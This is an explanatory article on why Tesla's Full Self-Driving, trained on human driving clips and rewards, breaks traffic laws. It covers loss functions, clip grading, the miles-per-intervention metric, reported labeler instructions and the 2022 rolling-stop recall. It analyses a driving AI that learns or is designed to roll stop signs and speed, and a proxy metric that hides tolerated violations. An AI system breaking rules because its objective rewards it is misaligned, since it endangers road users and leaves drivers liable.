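# Traffic-law compliance in Tesla Full Self-Driving, a system trained on human drivers

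## How a driving system learns from human drivers

Full Self-Driving is Tesla's driver-assistance software. With a person in the driver's seat, it steers, brakes, accelerates, changes lanes and makes turns along a navigation route, on both city streets and highways. Since version 12, which Tesla began releasing to customers in early 2024, the software has learned to drive mainly by copying recorded human driving. People constantly break traffic law, mostly in small ways such as rolling through stop signs, driving somewhat over the limit and forcing their way into gaps. A system that learns from them could pick up those habits too. It could also break the law because Tesla chose to allow it or because the software misread the road, and an outside observer may not be able to tell these causes apart.

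The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, estimates that about 2.9 million Teslas have had the software. Tesla first sold the product as "FSD (Beta)" and now sells it in the United States as "FSD (Supervised)". The company added "Supervised" after California regulators accused it of misleading customers about what the software could do (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla has replaced the old name with Tesla Assisted Driving (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

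### Who answers for a violation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). FSD is a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes Level 2 as continuous help with both speed and steering while "you drive, you monitor". The important division for responsibility is between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an educational handout on the SAE scale, says of Level 2 and below that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. From Level 3 up, a person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on, although at Level 3 they must take over on request.

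Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, so according to NHTSA the driver is fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that the car can drive almost anywhere under supervision, and that the owner is responsible for its speed and control whether FSD is on or off. In one edition of the owner's manual, under the heading *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns that the system "may not always follow traffic rules and traffic controls".

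On July 21, 2026, an officer in Parker, Colorado, clocked a Tesla at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the man behind the wheel said he had not been driving. Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* (2026) reports that he blamed Autopilot, Tesla's more basic assistance system, while Electrek reported that the car was running FSD. Both are Level 2 systems, so he was responsible either way. According to KOSI 101's *Colorado man tries to blame speeding on Tesla autopilot* (2026), the officer told him, "The car doesn't have a driver's license," and ticketed him. Colorado State Patrol's *Colorado requires drivers to be responsible* likewise says that a driver still gets the citation for a traffic violation when automation is on.

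Legal responsibility for violations changes when nobody has to supervise the car. In Texas, where Tesla runs its Robotaxi ride service, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) makes an automated driving system of Level 3 or higher the legal operator whenever it is on. For cars capable of Level 4 or 5, any citation goes to the owner or to the company that holds the state's authorization. California has a different arrangement, described in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous vehicle commit an apparent violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the department within 72 hours.

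FSD (Supervised) falls under neither rule. The software sets the speed, but the fine goes to the driver, who may have had only a moment to intervene. NHTSA's investigation centers on whether drivers get enough warning and enough time to step in when FSD does something unexpected. People may slow down after a fine, but a ticket does not by itself change how FSD drives. That changes only when Tesla retrains the network or alters the code and settings around it.

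### Rules in code and examples on video

For years Tesla's engineers wrote the driving rules by hand. Walter Isaacson describes this in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, in a passage that Philip Greenspun reproduces on his blog. The software identified lane markings, pedestrians, vehicles and signals in the camera images, then applied rules such as stopping at red lights, not crossing double-yellow lines into oncoming traffic, and entering an intersection only when no car was coming fast enough to hit the Tesla. Applying such rules to complicated situations took hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code.

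A program of that kind contains traffic laws as explicit rules, so an engineer can find the lines that deal with red lights, read them and correct them. If the car runs a red light, either someone wrote an instruction that allowed it or something failed. For example, the cameras may have missed the signal, or the rule may have had a gap.

Version 12 replaced most of this. Musk demonstrated it in August 2023 and said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and the new version had "basically none" (Kothari, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, 2023). He added that it had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, giving cyclists room or stopping at stop signs. Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" for driving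 on city streets. "End-to-end" means that one network turns camera images into driving actions, with no separately programmed stages in between. The change seems to have been gradual. In Isaacson's account, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff describes a mixed system, in which the car's path came from the rules and "also" from a network that had learned from millions of examples of human driving.

One good reason to learn from human drivers is that written rules can conflict. If a delivery truck blocks the lane on a street with a double-yellow line, a strict ban on crossing leaves the car stuck behind it. An exception for blocked lanes needs conditions, such as how long the truck must have stood there and how far ahead the road must be clear, and those conditions need exceptions of their own. Human drivers settle such cases without much thought, and a large enough collection of recordings will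 include many examples. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI and Autopilot software, made a similar argument in an October 2025 post, saying that the system can learn subtle value judgments from real driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. However, people also cross lines out of impatience, and an impatient driver and a sensible one may look exactly the same on video.

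### What the training minimizes

Engineers call the learned function a policy. It takes in a description of the situation and puts out a driving action. Imitation learning means training a policy to reproduce what people did, and each recorded stretch of human driving that serves as an example is a demonstration. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the formula for the simplest and most common version, behavior cloning. Take $N$ recorded moments. In moment $i$ the situation was $s_i$ (camera images, the car's own speed, the route) and the human did $a_i$ (a steering angle, some pressure on the pedal, a short planned path). Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to make this quantity as small as possible:

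$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the policy's action in that situation, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that action is from the human's. $L$ is the average of this loss over all the recordings. The loss is typically the squared difference for continuous quantities such as speed, and cross-entropy for a choice among separate options. Cross-entropy is small when the policy gave a high probability to what the human did.

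The textbook formula has no term for traffic law, whether speed limits, red lights or fines, though Tesla's own training surely has more parts than this formula. A speed-limit sign may well be visible in $s_i$, and the network may well learn to respond to it, but it learns the response that the recorded drivers had. If those drivers habitually drove five over the posted limit, the network learns to drive five over whatever limit the sign shows.

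An invented example puts numbers on this. On a road with a 35 mph limit, half the recorded drivers do 36 mph and half do 44, and nothing in the recordings separates the situations of the slower drivers from those of the faster ones. Suppose first that the policy must give a single speed, $v$, and that the loss is the squared error. The average loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-36)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v-44)^2 = (v-40)^2 + 16$$

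and a few values show how it behaves:

| Policy's speed (mph) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 35 | 41 |
| 36 | 32 |
| 40 | 16 |
| 44 | 32 |
| 45 | 41 |

The policy learns to drive at 40, five over the limit, even though no driver on the road chose that speed. A policy that obeys the law by holding 35 scores badly. It scores the same as one that drives at 45, and worse than one that copies the faster half of the drivers.

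Averaging is a poor way to copy people when they split into distinct groups. At a fork where half the drivers go left and half go right, the average path runs into the barrier. Rahmani and colleagues describe a range of models that instead represent several possible behaviors, each with its own probability. Trained with cross-entropy loss, such a policy would assign probability one half to 36 mph and one half to 44. If it then draws its speed from those probabilities, it drives 36 on half its trips and 44 on the other half. Moving any probability to 35 would raise the loss, because it would take probability away from speeds that people drove. The squared-error policy blends the two habits instead, but neither policy learns to drive 35, because nobody in the data drove at that speed.

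Adding more drivers in the same proportions, even ten million of them, would still produce a speed of 40 mph. If the developer instead discarded every recording above 40 mph, both policies would learn to drive at 36 mph, one over the limit instead of five. The choice of demonstrations therefore matters a great deal, and Tesla says it keeps only good ones. A developer can also build the law into the system in other ways, such as a hand-written cap on the network's output speed.

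Reinforcement learning does not require the policy to match a human driver. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training shifts it toward actions that bring a higher total reward over time. The reward includes a penalty for speeding only if a developer chooses to add one. Rahmani and colleagues list the typical objectives as progress toward the goal, lane keeping, collision avoidance and passenger comfort.

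### Designed, inherited and error violations

When a car running software trained on human drivers breaks a traffic law, the cause may be the developer's choices, the behavior of those drivers, or a simple mistake.

A designed violation is one that the developer wrote into the software or offers as a setting. For example, the page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* in one version of Tesla's owner's manual describes a setting called Max Speed Offset, which lets the owner choose a percentage by which FSD may exceed the detected speed limit when necessary to match the flow of traffic. With the offset at 10 percent, a car may go 55 mph on a 50 mph road. Because this speeding comes from a setting, it can be explained without examining the neural network.

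An inherited violation is one the policy learns from demonstrations in which the recorded drivers broke the law in the same way. The rolling stop is a familiar example. At an empty intersection, the car slows to walking pace at the stop sign and continues without fully stopping, as many people do. This can happen even if nobody at the company wanted it. The 40 mph in the invented example is also an inherited violation.

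An error violation results from misperception or a wrong decision, not from copying the training drivers. For example, a car might treat the neighboring turn lane's green arrow as its own signal and drive straight through a red light. Nearly all the drivers in the recordings would have waited there, so faithful copying would have made the car stop. Imitation learning can still cause such errors. Rahmani and colleagues describe one cause, covariate shift, in which a policy trains on situations that human drivers got into, but on the road its own small deviations lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where its mistakes compound. A policy may also have learned to follow the wrong cue.

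Evidence that a traffic violation was designed into the system is mostly found in menus, manuals, release notes or source code that a regulator obtains. The behavior should also change as soon as the owner changes the setting that controls it.

It is harder to prove that the car learned a violation from human drivers. The best evidence would be a count of how often drivers in the training recordings committed the same violation in similar places, but Tesla holds those recordings. Outsiders can look for the pattern that copying should produce. The violation should be common among human drivers, and the car should commit it smoothly and often, in good light and on ordinary roads, while its display shows that it has detected the sign. The violation should also become less frequent when Tesla retrains the network on different demonstrations. This last test is probably the most informative, but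 it depends on Tesla disclosing what it changed.

If a violation is an error, we would expect human drivers to rarely do the same thing in the same spot, and we would expect such violations to cluster around confusing layouts, glare or half-hidden signals. Some complaints to NHTSA suggest errors of this kind, with drivers alleging that FSD failed to detect or display the correct state of a traffic light. The agency is examining whether FSD can detect signals and display them to the driver, and whether it responds to them properly. The display is imperfect evidence, however, because an end-to-end network may not base its actions on what the screen shows. A red light on the screen therefore does not prove that the policy took the red light into account.

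Some cases will fall between the categories. If a developer finds that its policy has learned an illegal habit and releases the policy anyway, the habit is close to a design choice. A speed offset sets how far over the limit the car may go, and the learned policy may determine how much of that allowance the car uses on a given street. A single trip at 41 mph on a 35 mph road could result from the owner's setting, the drivers in the training data, or a misread sign. To find out which, an investigator would need the setting, the limit the car detected at the time, and data from many more trips on the same road.

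## How Tesla says it selects good driving to copy

Tesla says it trains only on people who drove well. If its selection removed every illegal maneuver, the network would have no human violations to copy, so whether it learns to break traffic laws from people depends heavily on what Tesla counts as driving well and who decides. The fullest account of the selection is in the chapter *Cars that learn from humans* in Isaacson's biography of Musk.

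### The graders in Buffalo

Dhaval Shroff and his colleagues called their project the "neural network path planner". By early 2023 it had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Isaacson raises the concern that such a system would only be as good as the average driver. Shroff said it would not, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well."

Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched the videos and graded them. Musk asked them to pick out the driving expected of "a five-star Uber driver", and the clips that met this standard became the training data. Isaacson does not describe the grading scale, the share of clips that failed, or how labelers were supposed to handle clips of good but illegal driving.

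By mid-April 2023, the team had found that the network did not work well with fewer than a million clips and started getting really good after one and a half million. Tesla could collect clips from almost two million cars on the road.

People could probably have graded that many clips by hand. The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023) reports that the Buffalo staff numbered 675, including hundreds of labelers, in February 2023, up 54 percent in six months. If 300 labelers each graded one clip a minute for six hours a day, they would get through 108,000 clips a day, and 1.5 million in about 14 working days. If only one clip in ten passed, collecting 1.5 million good ones would take about 140 working days, which is slow but possible. These rates are guesses, and the labelers also had other work, such as marking pedestrians and street signs.

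### What a five-star ride leaves in

When Uber passengers rate a ride, they consider hard braking, swerving, wrong turns and whether they arrived late. Few compare the speedometer with the speed limit signs, and someone hurrying to the airport may be glad when the driver rolls through an empty intersection. Musk's standard would still exclude plenty of illegal driving, such as tailgating or running red lights in traffic, because most passengers would hate it. It would do much less to exclude violations that passengers don't notice or mind.

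A short calculation shows when grading changes what the network learns. Let $p$ be the share of recorded drivers who break some rule, $a$ the fraction of their clips that the graders pass, and $b$ the fraction of lawful clips that they pass. The share of rule-breaking clips in the training data is then

$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

If the graders pass both kinds of clip equally often, $a$ equals $b$ and $p'$ equals $p$. They may have thrown out half the recordings, but the habit is exactly as common as before. Take an invented stop sign at a quiet intersection where 60 percent of drivers roll through:

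| How the graders treat the stop | Rolling clips passed | Full-stop clips passed | Rolling stops in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pay no attention to it | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| They prefer the brisker drive | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| They reject rolling stops but miss one in ten | 10% | 80% | 16% |
| They reject every rolling stop | 0% | 80% | 0% |

All four sets of graders could sincerely say that they kept only situations the driver "handled well". If they like a quick, smooth ride, their grading can even make the illegal habit more common. The habit disappears only if someone tells the graders to look for it and they rarely miss it. Some violations are easy to miss. For example, a sign that bans turns on red may be on screen for only a second or two, and whether a turn is legal can depend on the state or country.

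Tesla may also have had a reason not to reject every illegal clip. Shroff tried to persuade Musk that the network planner was worth the trouble by showing him how it handled a road littered with trash cans, fallen traffic cones and debris. According to Isaacson, the car steered around the obstacles, "crossing the lane lines and breaking some rules as necessary". Elluswamy (2025) showed computer vision researchers a similar case in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, in which a car moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. The view ahead was clear and nobody was coming, and he said the car should definitely do this.

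Most people would agree with him about the puddle, and traffic codes often let drivers go around an obstruction when the way is clear. If graders rejected every clip with a crossed center line, they would lose the examples that teach the system to do this, but accepting every such clip would also let in drivers who crossed out of impatience.

### Miles per intervention

Musk also told the team to increase the average distance that FSD cars traveled without a human intervening. According to Isaacson, he described the goal as "higher miles between interventions" and wanted the latest figure on the first slide at every meeting. The engineers displayed the average in real time on 85-inch monitors, and banged a gong near their desks whenever they solved a problem that had been causing interventions. If drivers kept grabbing the wheel in the same kind of situation, such as a merge, the team worked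 on both the written rules and the network until they had a fix.

Years later, Tesla was still displaying miles between interventions on two large screens in its Utah labeling office, according to Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. One former employee said the number "would go up and down like the stock market," with no consistent improvement.

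The measure has a blind spot for violations that drivers put up with. Suppose the car does something of type $k$ on average $r_k$ times per mile, and the driver intervenes on a fraction $q_k$ of those occasions. Then

$$\text{miles per intervention} = \frac{1}{\sum_k r_k\, q_k}$$

If $q_k$ is zero, the behavior drops out of the sum, however often it happens. With more invented numbers:

| Behavior | Times per 1,000 miles | Share that make the driver intervene | Interventions per 1,000 miles |
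|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Waiting too long at an intersection | 50 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 |

The total is 7.8 interventions, so the car averages 128 miles between them. If the engineers eliminate the red-light running, the average rises to 167 miles. If they instead teach the car to stop fully at all 200 stop signs, and drivers find this annoying enough to press the accelerator 2 percent of the time, interventions at stop signs rise from one to four. The average then falls 27 percent, to 93 miles, even though the engineers have removed 200 violations.

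Isaacson tells one anecdote that fits this pattern. In April 2023 Musk rode for 25 minutes through Palo Alto in a car running the new planner. He never touched the wheel, but he tapped the accelerator a couple of times because he found the car too cautious, such as when it was "too deferential at a four-way stop sign". Isaacson counts these taps as interventions but does not say whether the figure on the monitors included them. If the figure left them out, full stops would lower it less but would hardly raise it.

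Miles per intervention works much better for dangerous violations than for minor ones. A driver whose car heads into an intersection on red will usually grab the wheel or brake, if there is time. Some drivers will also step in over lesser offenses, because they would pay the fine. Isaacson gives no indication that Tesla put the metric directly into the training formula. The engineers used it to track progress, and it influenced what they chose to fix.

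Former labelers' accounts of speeding are consistent with this. Five of them told Reuters that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low-priority problem. A driver who is happy to go 10 mph over the limit does not intervene, so such speeding would barely affect the number on the screens. But there could be other reasons for the low priority. For example, Tesla lets owners influence how fast FSD drives, so its managers may have regarded speed as the customer's choice.

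### Searching the fleet for interesting driving

Isaacson's graders chose from a small collection by today's standards. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk posted in February, Elluswamy (2026) said that the fleet can produce roughly 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. Watching it all at normal speed would take 730,000 people working six-hour shifts. The Utah office had about 300 people in mid-2025, according to Reuters, so software has to make the first selection.

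In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy described three ways to select driving data. Tesla can set triggers for particular events, run small neural networks that detect particular scenarios, and compare the driving model's predictions with what happened, collecting the cases where the two differ. He said the aim is to get the right amount and quality of data. In February he put more weight on what is "interesting". He said Tesla wants to collect scenes such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road, rather than the ordinary highway driving that most people are doing.

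The third method can select driving that is interesting but not good. If the current model rolls through stop signs, drivers who also roll match its prediction, so the software skips them and collects clips of drivers who stop fully. Training on those clips would push the model toward obeying the law. But if the model already stops fully, the same software collects clips of drivers who roll. Someone or something still has to decide whether the human or the model was right when they disagree, and Elluswamy does not explain how Tesla does that.

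The preference for rare events could also affect testing. Elluswamy said in 2025 that a random sample of fleet data is mostly boring highway driving, and that Tesla builds balanced evaluation sets instead. This makes sense for finding crashes, but less so for finding a habit like driving five over the limit, which happens on ordinary, uneventful trips.

Tesla also trains a simulator, a network that takes in past video and a driving action and generates the video that would follow. To train it, he said, "You don't need optimal driving or something like that", because the simulator has to reproduce bad situations as well as good ones. This implies that the policy needs better driving to learn from than the simulator does, which supports Shroff's claim.

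By June 2026 the distinction was less clear. In another talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), at the computer vision conference CVPR, Elluswamy said that the simulator needs the same dataset as the policy, with the inputs and outputs swapped. Tesla may still choose better clips for the policy, but he did not say so. He said that people in the long tail, meaning the rare extremes, are dangerous drivers who "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun", and that FSD won't put you in such a situation. This claim is about danger, and people who roll through stop signs or drive slightly over the limit are not in the long tail. Elluswamy did not name obedience to traffic law as a standard for choosing data in any of the three talks.

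Tesla also pays people to test the software on public roads. The Drive's *Being a Tesla self-driving tester sounds like the most stressful job ever* summarizes an October 2024 Business Insider report on a team called Project Rodeo, whose drivers were trained to push FSD and Autopilot to their limits, which in practice meant coming close to a crash. Recordings of these tests would show how the software fails and how a trained driver intervenes, but they would be less useful as examples of ordinary lawful driving.

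### Rewards in simulation

Tesla no longer relies only on copying drivers. Elluswamy said in 2025 that just training on a lot of driver data and scaling up might produce "open-loop" performance that looks amazing but may not carry over to the road. An open-loop test checks how closely the network's actions match those in a recording, so its actions don't affect what happens next, as they would on the road.

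Tesla connects the policy to the simulator. The policy chooses an action, the simulator generates the next moment of video for all eight cameras, the policy responds to that video, and the cycle repeats. This allows reinforcement learning, because Tesla can let the simulated car drive for a long time and score what happens. At the February talk, an audience member asked whether Tesla gives rewards or penalties when the car collides. Elluswamy said, "Yeah, we do," and added that either a model or an explicit collision check can supply them.

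A penalty for collisions covers only part of traffic law. A car can roll through an empty intersection, or drive 44 mph on an open road with a 35 mph limit, without hitting anything. If the reward also favors progress toward the destination, as is common in such systems, training would push the policy toward harmless-looking violations that save time. Elluswamy did not list the other terms in Tesla's reward.

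In the April 2026 release notes for FSD v14.3, quoted by Electrek, Tesla says that it upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training. In the copy of the notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla says that it added rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla also improved how FSD handles traffic lights at complex intersections, including when to stop on yellow, by training on hard examples from the fleet.

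Reward training on traffic signals presumably requires Tesla to score whether the car responded correctly, so the reward probably includes some traffic law. Tesla doesn't say in the notes how it does this or how heavily it counts a mistake. Reward training also makes it harder to tell what caused a violation. A car trained only by copying drivers may run a yellow light because they do. If the car has also had reward training, the cause could be Tesla's decision to penalize a hard stop more than a late entry into the intersection.

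Tesla also uses the simulator to check old failures. In Elluswamy's example, a car passed too close to someone walking a dog, until the driver intervened. Tesla regenerated the scene and ran newer software in it, and the car gave the pedestrian more room. Elluswamy said in February that the regenerated scene had lost a stop sign, which he called "not the important detail". He was right for a test of how the car treats pedestrians, but a test like this would not show whether the new version still rolls through the sign, because the example started from an intervention and kept only the details that had mattered to the driver.

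### Workers who ignored the signs

In September 2024 Business Insider published a report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers who labeled clips from customers' cars. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. A former worker thought the aim was to make the system drive like a human rather than "a robot that's just following the rules".

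*Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) quotes the same worker calling this "a driver-first mentality". Labelers could see video from several countries in a single workflow and had to know the local rules for each. In Driving.co.uk's *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*, one worker said that the instructions made colleagues uncomfortable. When some objected, managers sometimes listened and at other times said something like "mind your business and your pay grade".

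If the accounts are accurate, they conflict with the idea that Tesla filtered out illegal driving, at least for these two signs. The instruction's effect on the car is much less certain, because "ignore the sign" could refer to different tasks.

A labeler marking objects in the video might have left the sign unmarked. A car running the older, rule-based software that had never learned to detect the sign would treat the turn as legal. An end-to-end network still receives the image of the sign, so it could learn to wait without a label if most of the recorded drivers waited there.

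A labeler who grades driving might instead have approved a clip of an illegal turn, which would put the violation directly into the demonstrations. The published accounts are closer to the milder possibility that workers did not train the system to obey the signs. None describes a worker who knowingly approved an illegal turn as a good example.

The date of the instructions matters for the same reason, but the workers are anonymous, and the accounts give neither the date nor the software version they were working on. Version 12 had reached customers only that year, so some workers may have been describing the older system. A comment under Greenspun's November 2023 post is slight evidence that the older system had this problem. An enthusiastic FSD owner listed the situations in which he usually took over, and wrote that the car sometimes tried to turn right at a "no right on red". Customers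 did not yet have version 12, so the network planner cannot have been the cause. One blog comment doesn't establish much, but it fits better with a car that had not learned to use the sign than with one copying illegal turns.

Whichever job the workers meant, an instruction like this would make it harder to tell whether a violation was learned from human drivers or designed by the company. People do turn on red where a sign forbids it, and a network could learn that from them. But if a manager told staff to leave the sign out of training, the violation would also reflect a choice by the company.

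Tesla did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment or answer detailed questions from Reuters in 2026. Its British press office had not replied to Driving.co.uk when the site published its article. Elluswamy's talks are the closest thing to a public reply, and he did not mention the labelers' claims in them.

### Whose complaints come first

Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized full self driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024) covers a July 2024 report for which Business Insider interviewed over a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of them anonymously. They said that Tesla meticulously examined footage from Musk's own cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers when it looked for problems to fix.

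This gives a few people's tastes extra weight, and Musk, judging by his taps on the accelerator in Palo Alto, preferred a car that hesitated less. It need not make the software less lawful, since a YouTuber who films FSD running a red light gives Tesla a strong reason to fix that intersection. Four of the former employees who spoke to Reuters described a similar pattern later on, with managers often starting new labeling projects after a news report or social media post showed FSD making a mistake. One such project dealt with railroad crossings, after news reports of Teslas failing to stop at them.

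Tesla's work on school buses shows that this kind of attention can be directed at a legal duty. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children. The Dawn Project, a technology-safety group, ran advertisements during the 2023 and 2024 Super Bowls that showed FSD failing to stop. Five former labelers told Reuters that Tesla had teams working specifically on the software's trouble recognizing school buses. The labelers did not report similar teams for speeding. Tesla promised a better response to school buses in its v14.3 notes, and in June 2026 Elluswamy showed a video of a driverless Robotaxi in Houston waiting for all the children to get off. One video does not prove that the problem is solved, and former labelers said that FSD had still been struggling with school buses in recent months.

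## Stop signs, from a programmed rolling stop to a trained full stop

Long before FSD learned to drive from video, it rolled through some stop signs because Tesla had programmed it to. The "rolling stop" function arrived on October 20, 2020, in a software release for the limited group of owners then testing FSD Beta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that Tesla filled in, lists the conditions. The car would go through without stopping only if:

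- the owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings
- the intersection was an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign
- the car was traveling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach
- every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

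If any of these conditions was not met, the car came to a complete stop. The threshold of 5.6 mph is 2.5 meters per second, about the speed of a slow jog.

Tesla deliberately programmed this violation. Human habits may have inspired it, but no network had to learn it from them. Owners switched it on by choosing a driving profile. Streetsblog (2022) reported that the "average" and "assertive" profiles included rolling stops, and according to InsideEVs only the "chill" profile always stopped fully. The recall report makes clear that the function was for ordinary stop signs, though one fan blogger suggested that Tesla probably meant optional stops, such as when pulling out of a driveway.

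### The recall

Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the rolling-stop function, and on January 20 it decided to recall 53,822 cars. A software release due in early February would disable the function over the air, and later releases would keep it disabled.

Tesla describes its decision as voluntary. In a statement to The Verge, which techyes reproduces, NHTSA said the decision followed discussions "about our concerns". The agency argued that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", as TheBlaze quotes it from Reuters.

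Musk replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He wrote that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians, according to Claims Journal (2022). The written conditions allowed nearly three times that speed, although the cars may usually have stayed below that maximum.

Tesla could remove the behavior quickly because it was a separate function that could be turned off. The company decided on the recall ten days after the first meeting and began sending out the fix a few weeks later. But Fortune (2023) reported that a much larger recall in February 2023 again listed failing to stop completely among FSD's faults.

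### Is a slow roll dangerous?

In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, Brad Templeton (2022) argued that the recall was probably a terrible idea, even though he thought FSD did vastly more dangerous things. In the comments under his post, he wrote that rolling stops at deserted intersections are safe and that a car at rolling-stop speed can stop in 1.1 feet. Many countries use yield signs or roundabouts where Americans use stop signs, and he said their safety records are better. He also objected to NHTSA's use of its power, pointing out that any other car will drive straight through a stop sign if nobody brakes, and that the agency has never banned a cruise control that can be set to 100 mph.

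The figure of 1.1 feet is about right for hard braking on dry pavement, but it excludes the distance travelled before the brakes come on. If the software misses a cyclist and the supervising driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car doing 5.6 mph covers another 12 feet, roughly the width of a traffic lane. Templeton accepted that an inattentive driver could hit somebody if the car's perception totally failed, but answered that this is true everywhere the car drives.

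A commenter on the same post quotes the safety analyst Philip Koopman, who objected that Tesla was "removing agency from the human driver in deciding when to break the law". In his view, people who selected the profile didn't really know what they were agreeing to, yet they would bear all the liability if the car hit a cyclist or a child. This could be a good objection even if Templeton is right about the physical risk.

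There is little crash evidence to settle the matter. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function in the 15 months it was available. This is mildly reassuring, but the recall report doesn't include the number of rolling stops. Even a million of them without a crash would be compatible with a true rate of about one crash per 330,000 rolling stops.

Some research on human drivers supports Templeton. Stokes and colleagues (2000), quoted in the cycling-law blog post *Stop Sign Compliance*, studied crashes at rural intersections where only the minor road has stop signs. They concluded that most crashes seemed to happen because drivers failed to see oncoming vehicles or misjudged their speed, and that disregard for the sign was not the primary cause. However, Tesla's function worked only at all-way stops on slow roads, where everyone else should be stopping too. Stopping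 also gives a driver more time to look and judge, which might prevent some of the errors Stokes and colleagues describe.

A full stop may also increase the risk of a rear-end crash, because a driver who expects the car ahead to keep rolling may run into it when it halts. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* reports clear evidence of "California rolls" by many of the people measured driving set routes in Los Angeles. The paper suggests that self-driving systems could use such data to behave more like people, for example to avoid rear-end crashes.

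NHTSA had a fair case for insisting on a full stop. Rolling through an empty intersection at 2 mph is probably close to harmless, but the software has to determine that the intersection is empty. Tesla had warned FSD Beta testers by email that the software might malfunction at the most inopportune moments, according to *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023).

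### The August 2023 demonstration

In late August 2023 Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running an unreleased build of version 12, with Elluswamy beside him. He said the new software had no code for stop signs. If so, it had no rolling-stop function to disable, and the car's behavior at a sign depended on training.

Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk said barely 5 percent of drivers come to a complete stop at stop signs, and that his companion corrected the figure to 0.5 percent. Kothari attributes the lower figure to Elluswamy, who was citing data that Tesla had analyzed. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

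If so, Tesla knew that ordinary recordings would teach the network to roll, and added something to the training to prevent it. Grading clips would hardly have been enough by itself. At a full-stop rate of 0.5 percent, a grader who accepted only full stops would have had to reject 199 of every 200 recordings.

The special training had not fully worked by then. Kothari reports that at one intersection the car slowed for the stop sign but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. The car seems to have learned this violation from human drivers, since it did smoothly, on a sunny day, what most people do. But this was a single stop, and the software could also have misjudged where the line was.

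Later in the drive, the car started to go through a red light. Tangermann reports in *Elon Take the Wheel* that Musk exclaimed "Ohhh, intervention!" as he took over, and said this was why Tesla had not yet released the software to the public. Few of the drivers in Tesla's recordings would have set off into that intersection on red, so the car was more likely making an error than imitating them.

### How many people stop fully

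Researchers have counted full stops for decades. *Stop Sign Compliance* collects results from four academic studies, by Feest, McKelvie, Trinkaus, and Lebbon and colleagues, along with counts from Gwinnett County, Georgia, and the city of Portland. The academic studies counted drivers who stopped when no other traffic forced them to.

| Count | Full stops | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Feest (1968) | about 15% | another 58% rolled at 2–10 mph, and 22% went through at 10–20 mph |
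| McKelvie (1986) | 24.1% | the car had to stand still for two seconds |
| Trinkaus (1997) | about 37%, falling to 1% | four residential T-intersections over 17 years |
| Gwinnett County (1997) | 7.4% | all-way stops; 11.1% disregarded the sign completely |
| Portland (2006–07) | 22% | motorists only |
| Lebbon and colleagues (2007) | 4.6% | one stop sign |

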